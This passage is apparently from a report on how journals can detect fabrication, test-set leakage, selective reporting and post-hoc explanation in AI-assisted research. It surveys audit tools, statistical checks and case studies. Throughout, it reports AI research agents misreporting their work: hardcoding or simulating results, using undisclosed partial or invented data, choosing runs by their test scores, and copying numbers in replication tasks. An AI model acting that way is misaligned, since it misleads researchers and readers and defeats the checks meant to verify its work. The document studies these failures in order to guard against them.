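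2. **Static analysis.** It reads the code and any existing logs without running anything, and settles the claims that they clearly support or contradict.
3. **Execution.** It runs the experiments needed to settle the remaining claims.
4. **Verdict.** It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code or a run supports the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper |
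| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the one in the paper |
| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from the program's output |
| No code files | The agent finds no code for the claim |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant code exists, but not enough to decide |

When a claim has several faults, the agent records the one that comes earliest in the experiment, so a data problem takes priority over a wrong number. One paper reported that a method had a success rate of 85.5%. The paper defined success as finishing a task within a step limit, but the script produced the figure by adding random noise to 0.85. FabScore classed this as experiment fabrication.

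Six researchers checked 144 fabrication verdicts that FabScore gave on 30 papers and confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%. They did not look for fabrications that FabScore had missed, so the share it catches is unknown. FabScore reached that precision with Anthropic's Claude Code but only 80.1% with OpenAI's Codex, mostly because Codex labelled claims as fabricated when the evidence was merely thin. A journal would have to test the tool again whenever it changed the model.

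Chen and colleagues then applied FabScore to 6,978 claims in 144 papers. The papers came from three AI research systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems were the main authors and people could help. MLR-Agent is the agent from the MLR-Bench study.

| Source | Verified | Not checkable | Fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
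| MLR-Agent (2025) | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The finding that 11.7% of claims in the accepted conference papers were fabricated makes those papers look better than they were, because FabScore could check fewer than a third of the claims. Of the claims it could check, 37% were fabricated. A requirement that counted only proven fabrications would reward authors for leaving out code, so it should also limit the share of claims that nobody can check.

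FabScore uses "fabrication" to cover wrong formulas, bugs and steps in a different order from the paper's, as well as reports of things that do not exist. About 590 of the 1,479 claims counted as fabricated, or about 8% of all the claims, involved simulated, hardcoded or mock values. The rest were still mismatches that a reader would want to know about, but many could have been mistakes in describing or coding real work.

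FARS is the newest of the systems, and its low rate suggests that developers can prevent most of these faults. It also shows how quickly the older rates go out of date. The conference's AI reviewers raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims in its papers, relying mainly on contradictions within the text.

### Matching the numbers

FabScore checks a finished paper, so it has to work out which calculation each number came from. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, instead ask the writing agent to say so as it types. For every number it adds or changes, the agent supplies a "recipe", a few lines of Python that calculate the value from the raw data. A program then reruns the recipe and applies three rules:

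- The recipe's value must round to the printed number. For a number with d decimal places, the two may differ by at most ½ × 10⁻ᵈ.
- The recipe must read at least one raw data file, and every file it reads must have existed before the writing session and be unchanged.
- The recipe may not contain the printed number or do its own rounding.

Suppose the paper gives an accuracy of 84.8% and the recipe returns 81.8421. The difference exceeds the permitted 0.05, so the number fails, and the agent gets the correct value to use instead.

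Nguyen and Bagci compared PaperAnchor with searching the files for a matching value, using a random sample of 300 numbers that agents had written or changed. Two AI audits agreed that 13 of the numbers were wrong and 193 were right. PaperAnchor caught 12 of the 13 errors and the search caught one. Each wrongly flagged about 12% of the correct numbers. As in *Beyond fabrication*, wrong numbers usually had a close match somewhere in the files. The search also flagged correct new values that no file contained.

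People then recomputed 122 of the numbers by hand and found 16 errors. PaperAnchor had caught 14 of them. It missed the other two because the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one case, the paper counted 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so only 12 were distinct. An audit by Claude Opus 5.5 caught 12 of the 16 errors, including both that PaperAnchor missed.

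Whether the check ran automatically also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers planted up to six errors in each of 24 drafts and had an agent revise them. With no check, an average of 3.08 errors remained. When the agent could call PaperAnchor but did not have to, 2.96 remained. When PaperAnchor ran automatically after each edit, none remained, even if the agent was told not to weaken the headline results. All the agents were Claude models, so other companies' models may behave differently. A journal could likewise run the check on every upload instead of advising authors to use it.

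PaperAnchor and FabScore catch different faults. PaperAnchor's check is quick and gives the same answer every time, but it doesn't test whether the raw data are real. If a script had saved simulated successes to a file, a recipe could average them correctly and pass. FabScore could catch the simulation because it examines the code that made the file, but it is slower and its result depends on a model's judgment. A journal could require recipes for all numbers and send the headline results for a FabScore-style audit.

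Authors can supply such links on a large scale. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

A paper can contain false statements even when its numbers match the results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) recounts how Claude Fable 5, while helping with that paper, presented accurate tables from the result files alongside three unsupported claims about the study's design, one of which misdescribed the purpose of a script. The author noticed inconsistencies and checked the source documents. Rerunning the code cannot test a claim about what a script is for, so someone has to compare the methods section with the code.

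### Keeping test data out of training

Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three sets. They train the method on the training set, choose settings with the validation set, and compute the final score on the test set. Data leakage happens when information from the test set affects training or the choice of settings.

A small leak of test examples into the training set can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a method is right 70% of the time on new examples, but 200 of the 1,000 test examples are also in the training set and the method has memorised them. It will get those 200 right, along with 560 of the other 800, and score 76%, and rerunning the code will reproduce that score without revealing the leak.

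To provoke leakage, Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle that could not have been in any model's training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "the number of squares is even", determines whether it is accepted. They secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test set. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would therefore score 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the test answers had leaked.

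Neither AI Scientist-v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data in 20 runs each. Some scores still exceeded the limit because a system had used only part of the data or made up its own. AI Scientist-v2 did this in five runs, three of which scored 100%. Agent Laboratory did it in two runs, and neither of the resulting papers mentioned it. The limit exposed a fault that the test wasn't designed to catch, which is a good argument for setting such limits wherever possible. *SciIntegrity-Bench* turned the idea into a pass-or-fail rule that counts unexplained accuracy well above 70% on a similar puzzle as fabrication.

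A journal can make three other checks, even though it can't reverse the answers in an author's own dataset. Software can search for examples that appear in both the training and test sets, including near-copies such as two photographs of the same object. A reader can check that the code separates the test set before any step that uses the whole dataset, such as rescaling the values. The reader can also remove the test file and retrain the model. If the training program stops with an error or produces a different model, it may have been reading the file.

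None of this helps if the method uses a large language model whose training text included a public test set. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training text, so the only good protection is new test data.

### Choosing the benchmark, baseline and metric

A score can be correct and free of leakage but still come from a comparison that favours the new method. To test how systems choose benchmarks, Luo and colleagues made 20 versions of their puzzle, in five grades of difficulty, and asked each system to choose four. The versions had random names, but the systems could see the best score so far on each, and high scores indicated which versions were easy.

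AI Scientist-v2 chose the easy versions more often when it could see the scores (47.1% of its choices) than when it could not (18.0%). Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four options on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. List order is no better a reason than ease for choosing a benchmark, though relying on it is not cheating, and whoever wrote the list could have influenced the result through its order.

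The test for metrics was similar. The researchers invented two equally reasonable scores, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They reversed the answers for selected rows to make one score or the other look worse, then checked whether a system reported only the better one. They found no sign of this. But Agent Laboratory reported only the shape score in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first. When the colour score came first, it reported both in 17 of 20. AI Scientist-v2 used neither score in 16 of its 40 runs and reported something else, such as training loss.

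A journal can guard against careless and self-serving choices by asking authors to name their benchmarks and main metric before the final test, and to explain why they left out any benchmark that recent papers on the same problem use. If they change the metric later, they can report results for both metrics.

Luo and colleagues did not test the choice of baseline, which can distort a comparison just as much. If an author tries fifty settings for the new method and one for the old, some of the apparent gain comes from the extra tuning. Both methods should get the same number of attempts. The checker can also run the old method's original code to see whether it does better than the author's version of that method.

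### Counting the runs that the paper does not report

Luo and colleagues tested for selective reporting by checking how each system chose among its own experiments. They took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores, then reversed the test scores so that the best experiment on training and validation data had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test scores, as it should, would choose the same experiment as before.

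| Share of 200 choices | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory chose the best experiment on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist-v2 chose the best experiment on training and validation data | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist-v2 chose the worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly chose by test score, and AI Scientist-v2 did so more strongly. The experiment tested only the part of each system that makes the choice, so it does not show how much the scores in finished papers were inflated.

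Shah presented the work at a research integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were worth taking seriously. Jeff Clune, a developer of AI Scientist-v2, said they were not advocating that people simply publish what such systems produce. Shah's team wants logs that show what a system tried, what failed and what it reported.

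A simple calculation shows how much selection can add. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the baseline, and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point because of random choices in training. A single run is as likely to fall below the baseline's average as above it. But an author who makes several runs and reports the best will usually show a gain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gain is:

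| Runs made | Expected gain of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |

With ten runs, there is an 82% chance that at least one beats the baseline's average by a full point. Rerunning the program with the same seed would reproduce that run's score, so a reader needs the other nine runs to see that it was luck.

The same reasoning gives a minimum number of runs. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and d the smallest gain the author wants to claim. If the author averages n runs of each method, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. To achieve both, d must be about 2.8 times that standard deviation, which gives:

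n ≈ 16 × (σ/d)²

If σ is 1 point, a claimed gain of 1 point needs about 16 runs of each method, and a gain of half a point needs 64. A gain of 2 points needs only four by the formula, but six would be safer because four runs give a poor estimate of σ.

Nobody will train a very large model 64 times to confirm a half-point difference. An author who can afford only three runs should report all three and make a weaker claim, for example that the new method did about as well as the baseline.

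Even if a paper must report an average over 16 runs, an author could make several batches of 16 and report the best one. The paper should therefore list every run on the test set, including failures. Epoch AI's agents submitted the best of many near-identical runs, and they could not have hidden that selection under this rule.

Authors also need to try different versions of a method, and a requirement should not discourage that. They can choose the winning version on the validation set however they like, then rerun it on the test set with new seeds. If it won only by luck, its gain in the new runs should average about zero.

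It is hard to check that the list of runs is complete. The computing service could number the runs, so that a gap in the numbers shows a missing run. The journal could also ask for the computing bill. If the listed runs took 40 hours and the author paid for 400, the author should explain the difference, which may have a good reason, such as debugging. Neither record covers runs on a computer that the journal doesn't know about.

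### Testing on data the author never had

If an independent person holds the test data and the author submits only the program, most kinds of leakage become impossible, and the author can't choose between runs by their test scores. The data should be newer than any language model the method uses, because the model may otherwise have already learned the answers. Sometimes a program can generate fresh test data, as with the coloured shapes. Otherwise someone has to collect the data, which can take months.

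The author should get one attempt. If the holder of the data returns a score for each submission, an author who submits ten runs can choose among them and again expect a gain of 1.5 points.

The test set must also be large enough. For a method with 80% accuracy, 1,000 examples give a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a difference of 1 point could easily be chance. Comparing the two methods example by example usually gives a more precise estimate of the difference, since both are tested on the same easy and hard cases.

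New data won't correct a bad scoring program. The code in Miyai and colleagues' study exploited the fact that familiar and unfamiliar images were in separate batches, and it would have done the same with new images. Putting both kinds in the same batch would have exposed the fault.

A requirement for a claim such as "our method beats the baseline by 1 point" could look like this:

| Step | What the author supplies | It passes if |
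|---|---|---|
| Materials | Code, data, container, seeds and logs written by the computing service | A clean machine can run the code |
| Rerun | A command for each main result | The score falls within a tolerance fixed in advance |
| Numbers | A recipe for each number | Every value rounds to the printed number, and a reader finds that the main recipes calculate what the text says |
| Leakage | The code that divides the data | No test example appears in training, and training works without the test file |
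| Comparison | A dated list of benchmarks, baselines and metrics | The paper reports all of them, and each method got the same number of attempts |
| Runs | A list of every test run | The average gain holds up over enough runs, 16 per method if the standard deviation is 1 point |
| New data | A program that an independent person can run | The gain also appears on the hidden test set |

The last step takes the most resources, so a journal could require it only of papers that claim a method will work in general. Without it, the evidence supports only the claim that the method beat the baseline on the named benchmarks.

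### What a pass leaves open

AI agents will probably do much of the rerunning, and researchers use replication benchmarks to measure how well they can reproduce published work. PaperBench, for instance, asks an agent to replicate whole papers and grades the result against criteria that the papers' authors helped to write. Ding and colleagues say that these benchmarks reduce the question to whether the repository runs, the output matches or the work meets a list of criteria. They describe three ways in which an agent can get credit without having reproduced the result:

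- It does an easier task, such as running the method on part of the data, and reports that number. Fixing the data, metric and threshold beforehand prevents this.
- It invents a number or copies it from the paper. The log of the run would show that no such output exists.
- The grader is another AI model with the same blind spots, or the tolerance is too loose. A hidden check written by people, on papers newer than the model, is a better safeguard.

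A journal can make copying harder by removing the results from the paper before giving it to the agent. But a faulty reimplementation may still produce a score close to the published one by chance, so the checker also has to read the code.

A paper can pass every check on its numbers and still be poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question concerned the personas language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data in a table differ from the data a model expects. The agents had six days, $3,000 each to spend on model use, and GPUs for the experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

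The agents did all the engineering. They fixed problems with rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a single script that reproduced every result. Kirgis and colleagues read the code and logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. Five times, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught all five errors before the final draft.

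The reviewers nevertheless gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the paper on tables, the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "proof by example". The results could have supported a claim about the signals tested, but not about all possible signals. In the other paper, the agent seemed to have picked the personality traits by hand, and the reviewer thought one of its measures might be circular.

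These reviewers were not neutral, because they knew that an AI system had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The sample was also only two papers, and stronger models have appeared since. The researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, which makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

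AI reviewers had identified many of the same weaknesses. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Because that tool was given only bad papers, its rejections don't show whether it could recognise a good one. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also found that this reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation".

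The experiment with 936 agents supports the same conclusion. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced rigorous research but still needed human guidance. An editor can therefore rely on software to check whether a paper's numbers are sound, but should ask a specialist whether the experiment could have answered the question.

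## Medicine and social science: tracing the data and fixing the analysis in advance

Rerunning a program shows what it does with a dataset, but not where the dataset came from. Machine learning researchers can often ignore the question of origin, because they use public datasets that their whole field knows. In medicine and social science, the data mostly come from people whom readers will never meet, and the author may hold the only copy. Genuine data can also mislead if the author tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. A journal in these fields therefore has to ask for the history of both the data and the analysis.

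### From a questionnaire to a printed number

Suppose a researcher asks 20 nurses to rate their tiredness after a night shift from 1 to 5, and the paper reports an average of 3.47. The provenance of that number is a chain of records:

| Link in the chain | In the nurses' study | What a checker could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what produced the record | Nurses filled in paper forms on the ward | The scanned forms |
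| Permission | An ethics committee approved the study, and the nurses consented | The approval number and the consent form |
| Each later change | An assistant typed in the answers, and an AI agent removed the blanks | The file before and after each change |
| The line of code that made the number | Line 41 of a script calculated the average | The script and the file it read |

W3C PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, gives software a common vocabulary for such chains. An "entity" is a thing, such as a spreadsheet. An "activity" is something that uses or produces entities, such as cleaning the data. An "agent" is the person, organisation or software responsible for an activity. In simplified notation, part of the nurses' record would look like this:

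```
wasDerivedFrom(clean_data, raw_data)
wasGeneratedBy(clean_data, cleaning)
wasAssociatedWith(cleaning, AI_agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(AI_agent, researcher)
used(script_run, clean_data)
wasGeneratedBy(mean_tiredness, script_run)
```

The third and fourth lines are the useful ones for AI-assisted research, because they show that an AI agent changed the data and name the person it was working for.

RO-Crate (Research Object Crate) keeps a record of how files were produced together with the files themselves. An author puts the data, code and results in one folder and adds a metadata file that lists each item with its creator and licence. The metadata can also record which run of which program turned one file into another. Most such records cover only whole files, so a journal that wants to trace a single printed number could also ask for a short recipe that recalculates it, as PaperAnchor does.

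Both formats hold whatever somebody enters in them. An AI agent that had invented all 20 answers could describe them in flawless PROV. Hashes, timestamps and deposits make a record harder to change afterwards, but they have the same weakness:

| Record | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| A file hash, or checksum | The file is identical to the one that somebody hashed earlier | That the contents were ever true |
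| A timestamp from an outside service | The file existed by that date | That the author had not already seen the results, or made ten other versions |
| A deposit in a repository | A dated copy exists that the author cannot quietly replace | That anyone examined the contents |

In *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*, Dominy describes a fundamentally flawed dataset that its developer uploaded to Kaggle, a large platform for sharing data and code, and that later reached the medical literature. Anyone could have confirmed where the researchers who used it got the file, but that would not have shown how the developer had compiled it.

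### Checking the arithmetic

The easiest check needs only the paper and takes less than a minute. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) uses the fact that whole-number answers must add up to a whole number. If a paper reports that 20 nurses gave whole-number ratings averaging 3.47, those ratings would have to total about 69.4. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45, and 70 gives 3.50. The reported average is therefore impossible, so the paper contains a mistake or describes the data wrongly.

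If N answers have an average of M, reported to two decimal places, their total must be at least (M − 0.005) × N and less than (M + 0.005) × N. Here that range runs from 69.3 to 69.5 and contains no whole number.

Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 recent articles from leading psychology journals, and 36 of them had at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine datasets, and found a reporting error in each.

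An impossible average may have an innocent explanation. If one nurse left the question blank, the other 19 could have given a total of 66, and 66/19 is 3.47. If tiredness was the average of three questions, there were 60 answers, and 208/60 is also 3.47. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes such a dispute over a study of whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each score as a single rating and found impossible averages, but the researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of the averages possible. A journal should therefore ask the author for the number of answers and the scoring method before drawing any conclusion, and the provenance record ought to contain both.

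GRIM also loses power as samples grow. With 20 answers, only about 20 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so a randomly wrong average has roughly an 80% chance of failing. With 75 answers the chance is 25%. With 100 answers every ending is possible. For example, 100 nurses would average 3.47 if their answers totaled 347.

AI weakens the test further. GRIM may catch an invented average that an agent types straight into a table, but it won't catch one the agent calculates correctly from 20 invented answers. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) notes more generally that checks like GRIM were not designed for papers that a language model can produce whole, tables included. The test is still worth running on every submission because it takes almost no effort, but a pass is very weak evidence that anyone collected the data.

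*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) presents 21 checks for people who combine clinical trials in systematic reviews. The checks cover problems such as impossible averages, implausibly fast recruitment, and discrepancies between the paper and the trial's registration. Forty people tested a draft and took a median of 45 minutes per trial. The tool needs no patient-level data and is not meant to separate fraud from honest error.

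### Confirming that the source exists

The next check takes a few minutes if the source is public. A checker can look up the trial's registration and ask the ethics committee whether the approval number is genuine. For a public survey, the checker can download the data and confirm that the variables exist for the years in the paper and that the number of people matches. This check would have exposed the agent in *SciIntegrity-Bench* that reported 2,400 rows from an empty file.

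The existence of a source does not show that the author's data came from it. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, looked at 35 trials with flaws serious enough to have warranted retraction after publication, and 33 of them were in a public registry. Registering a trial means filling in a web form, which someone who plans to invent the patients can also do.

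### Looking at individual-level data

A trial's results table may contain a few dozen numbers, while the spreadsheet behind it, with one row per patient, contains thousands. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, tested how much difference the spreadsheet makes. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) assessed 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if it had enough false data to be fatally flawed.

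| | With patient-level data | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| Carlisle found false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Carlisle judged the trial a zombie | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

The 44% does not apply to all trials, though people often quote it as if it did. At first, the journal asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious. From early 2019 it asked for them from all authors in the seven countries that sent it the most manuscripts and, according to Bramley and colleagues, from any other authors whose trial it had provisionally accepted. Carlisle also made every judgement alone and counted both wrong calculations and invented patients as false data.

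A fairer comparison covers all submissions before and after the journal changed its policy, whether or not the journal had the spreadsheet. Carlisle found false data in 4% of trials before the change and 29% after it. Carlisle may have become more suspicious or experienced, which could explain part of that rise, but a sevenfold increase is hard to explain without the spreadsheets.

In 84% of the trials with false data, the summary figures for the patients at the start of the trial looked unremarkable. In one trial, which the journal had already published, the spreadsheet had 536 rows, and its copied blocks became visible only when Carlisle sorted the patients by age, height and weight. In another case, the trial's investigators explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

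Later work at the same journal supports asking for the data. Bramley and colleagues re-examined 209 trials from the final year of Carlisle's period and reported that the journal had patient-level data for all 35 of the worst trials. They found no other feature that reliably identified those trials. The trials and the original verdicts overlap with Carlisle's, so this is not independent confirmation.

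Bramley (2025), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, then tested whether authors would share their data and code. The journal requested both for 68 trials under review. It received patient-level data for 59 (87%), but complete code for only 24 (35%). For six trials, authors replied that they had found errors in their own manuscripts that nobody had pointed out, so the request seems worth making even if the editor never opens the files.

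Carlisle's results are now mainly of historical interest. Copied blocks and repeated sequences are typical of a person filling in a spreadsheet by hand. An AI agent can write a short program that simulates 500 patients with realistic ages, weights and blood pressures and no copied rows, so a spreadsheet without these patterns is weaker evidence that the data are real than it was in 2020.

A checker can trace some of the rows back to their origin. Suppose the checker picks ten patients at random and compares the spreadsheet with the hospital's own records. If a fifth of the patients are invented, the chance that all ten picks are real is about 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the checker will find at least one invented patient about 89% of the time. If only one patient in twenty is invented, that falls to about 40%, and the checker would need to pick about 59 patients to reach 95%.

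### Asking whoever holds the data

Only the data holder can confirm some facts. In November 2024 an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint about an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the preprint stated that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials and filed 39% more patents. The press covered the preprint widely, and researchers cited it in debates about AI and science.

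In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in the paper and had asked for its withdrawal (*Assuring an accurate research record*, 2025). Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two senior MIT economists whom the paper thanked in a footnote, had taken their concerns to the university.

MIT kept its findings confidential, citing student privacy law, so outsiders do not know whether the data were invented, altered, or real but misdescribed. MIT did not suggest in its statement that an AI system produced them. But the case shows how widely a paper can circulate when its readers cannot check with the source of its data. A reply from the company would have been much better evidence than the student's spreadsheet, which would not have settled the matter because someone who invents a table can also invent the underlying data.

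An editor who contacts a data holder could ask whether it collected the data, whether it gave them to this author and under what agreement, and whether the hash of the author's file matches that of its own copy. The editor should find the contact details independently, because an author who invents a dataset can also supply a false email address. If the data holder wants to stay anonymous in the paper, the editor can keep its name confidential.

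This check is the most demanding, since it may take weeks and the data holder may not answer. It is most useful when one author controls all access to the data. Carlisle mentions two retracted COVID-19 papers for which only one author had access to the patient data, which belonged to a company called Surgisphere. A journal could reasonably require that at least two authors have worked with the raw data and that one of them has no stake in the company that supplied it.

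### Real data, selective analysis

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) would pass every check described so far. The US government runs it in two-year cycles, with interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can download the results. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* argues that using such a respected dataset gives a paper "instant credibility", and that a paper mill can correlate the variables with each other until it finds an association.

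*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports a search that found 341 NHANES papers linking one factor to one health condition. About four such papers a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to October 9.

They did not measure how many authors had used AI. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but ready-made software for downloading and analysing NHANES could also have contributed. Either would have let researchers do the analyses in these papers with very little work.

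The latest survey has more than 700 variables. If none of them were related to depression, testing all 700 at the usual 5% level would still produce about 35 significant results, each of which could become a paper. The raw data would be genuine, the code would run, and the printed numbers would match its output.

Suchak and colleagues took the 28 papers on depression and corrected their results as if one team had run all 28 tests. The method, called Benjamini–Yekutieli, limits the expected share of false findings among those that count as significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each one:

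corrected p = p × 28 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28) ÷ rank

The sum in brackets is about 3.93. The paper on muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008, which ranked 15th, so its corrected value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 ÷ 15, or 0.059. That is above 0.05, so the result no longer counts as significant. Only 13 of the 28 results remained significant after the correction.

Researchers can object that this correction is strict and that the 28 papers came from different teams with different questions. Suchak and colleagues accept that the right number of tests is debatable. But 28 is probably too low, because it counts only published results. If the teams tried 300 factors and wrote up the 28 that worked, even the 13 results that survived the correction would need rechecking.

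The choice of years gives an author still more chances, because ten consecutive surveys offer 55 unbroken runs of years. Fourteen of the papers concerned a blood measure of inflammation, and ten of those used only part of the available data. Two of those ten linked the measure to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. An author might have a good reason to leave some years out, such as a missing variable, but the reader needs to see it.

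### Plans, and records of everything tried

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan before seeing the results. For an NHANES paper, a useful plan would name the factor, the measure of depression, the survey years, the variables to adjust for, the method for handling missing answers and the main statistical test. An author who later changes the plan can report both versions in the paper.

A registered plan is useful only if it is specific. Of the 209 anaesthesia trials, 93% were in a registry, but only 5% had registered an analysis plan detailed enough to compare with the paper. Nearly all of these trials would therefore have met a requirement for a registration number alone. Bramley and colleagues also found far more p-values just below 0.05 than just above it, which suggests that researchers were choosing among analyses or outcomes.

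Preregistration is also less reliable when the data are already public. In a clinical trial, the author can register the plan before the first patient enrolls. An author using NHANES can download the data, find a pattern and then preregister a plan to test for it. The timestamp would be genuine even though the plan came after the result. AI makes this worse because an agent can write and register a hundred plausible plans as easily as one. About five of them would reach significance at the 5% level by luck, and the author could publish those and leave out the rest.

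One remedy is to wait for new data. NHANES released data from its 2021–2023 survey in September 2024, so an author who had registered an analysis plan before then could have used those data for a fair test. However, the next release may be years away.

Data providers could also control access. Suchak and colleagues recommend that they issue access keys and application numbers, as UK Biobank does, and that every paper print its application number. An editor could then compare the paper with what the author had asked to study.

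If neither is possible, the author can supply a full record of the analyses. This used to be unreasonable to ask, since people forget what they have tried. But an AI agent's environment can automatically log the commands it runs, so the record takes almost no extra effort. Suppose the log lists 40 analyses, and the paper reports only the one with the lowest p-value, 0.008. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.32, so the result is no longer statistically significant. As with benchmark runs, the log should come from the computing service.

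Finance researchers have begun to combine these methods. In *Hard to Fool* (2026), an AI system proposes trading hypotheses but must register each one as a structured description before testing it. The system can use the final held-back data only once, and the paper reports both the rejected hypotheses and the successful ones. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes a package containing the analysis plans, data hashes and complete transcripts of the agents' work. A journal should want something close to this, but the author plans to deposit the package publicly only after acceptance, so outside readers can't use it to check the preprint's claims before then.

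### Explanations written after the result

A record of analyses also shows which came first, the explanation or the finding. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, demonstrated how little a reader can tell from the paper alone. They combined items from company accounts into 31,460 possible predictors of stock returns and kept the ones that passed a series of tests:

| Stage | Predictors left |
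|---|---|
| All combinations | 31,460 |
| Enough distinct data over at least 30 years | 17,074 |
| Significant in a first, simple test | 7,102 |
| Significant after stricter tests and adjustment for six known factors | 183 |
| Robust against closely related predictors in the literature | 96 |

Language models then named the 96 predictors and wrote 288 papers, three per predictor, each giving a different economic explanation for the same result.

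Only parts of the papers were generated, so it is misleading for Whittle and Harrer (2025) to call them "complete fake" papers in an article for a general audience. The accounting data were real, and ordinary statistical software ran the tests. The models wrote the names, hypotheses, prose and references, and some of the references do not exist. The listed author's name, "I. M. Harking", is a pun on HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known).

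The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), starts from 95 predictors. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote four papers about each, 380 in total, and the whole process took about 12 hours.

The numbers in these papers would pass a provenance check, but the introductions present a hypothesis as if the data had then tested it. The model wrote the explanation to fit a result that was already known. Because it could write three or four such explanations for the same predictor, the result cannot be evidence for any one of them over the others.

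Some economists would say this matters less than it seems. Novy-Marx and Velikov point out that Newton is supposed to have seen the apple fall before he thought of gravitation, and that referees in finance often demand an economic story for a finding that came from the data. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) compared 200 published predictors with ones mined mechanically from 29,000 accounting ratios. The mined predictors kept 51% of their strength after the original sample period, and the published ones kept only slightly more. Predictors that the original papers explained as a reward for risk did no better than mined ones, and perhaps a little worse.

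This is a good argument for taking mined patterns seriously, but also for giving the attached explanations no weight until somebody tests them. The evidence in one of the 288 papers would support the claim that the predictor was associated with returns in the sample, after a search through 17,074 candidates, but not an explanation such as "because investors overlook this risk." Novy-Marx and Velikov suggest deriving a new prediction from the explanation and testing that, which is a fair way to support it. A journal could ask for one such prediction, dated before the test, whenever a paper explains a pattern found by a search.

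### Simulated respondents

Social scientists have started asking language models to answer surveys as if they were people. Novy-Marx and Velikov mention that the economist John Horton calls these simulated subjects "homo silicus". A researcher might describe 1,000 imaginary voters to a model and ask how each would react to a new tax. This can be a cheap way to test a questionnaire, and it isn't deceptive if the researcher clearly describes the method in the paper.

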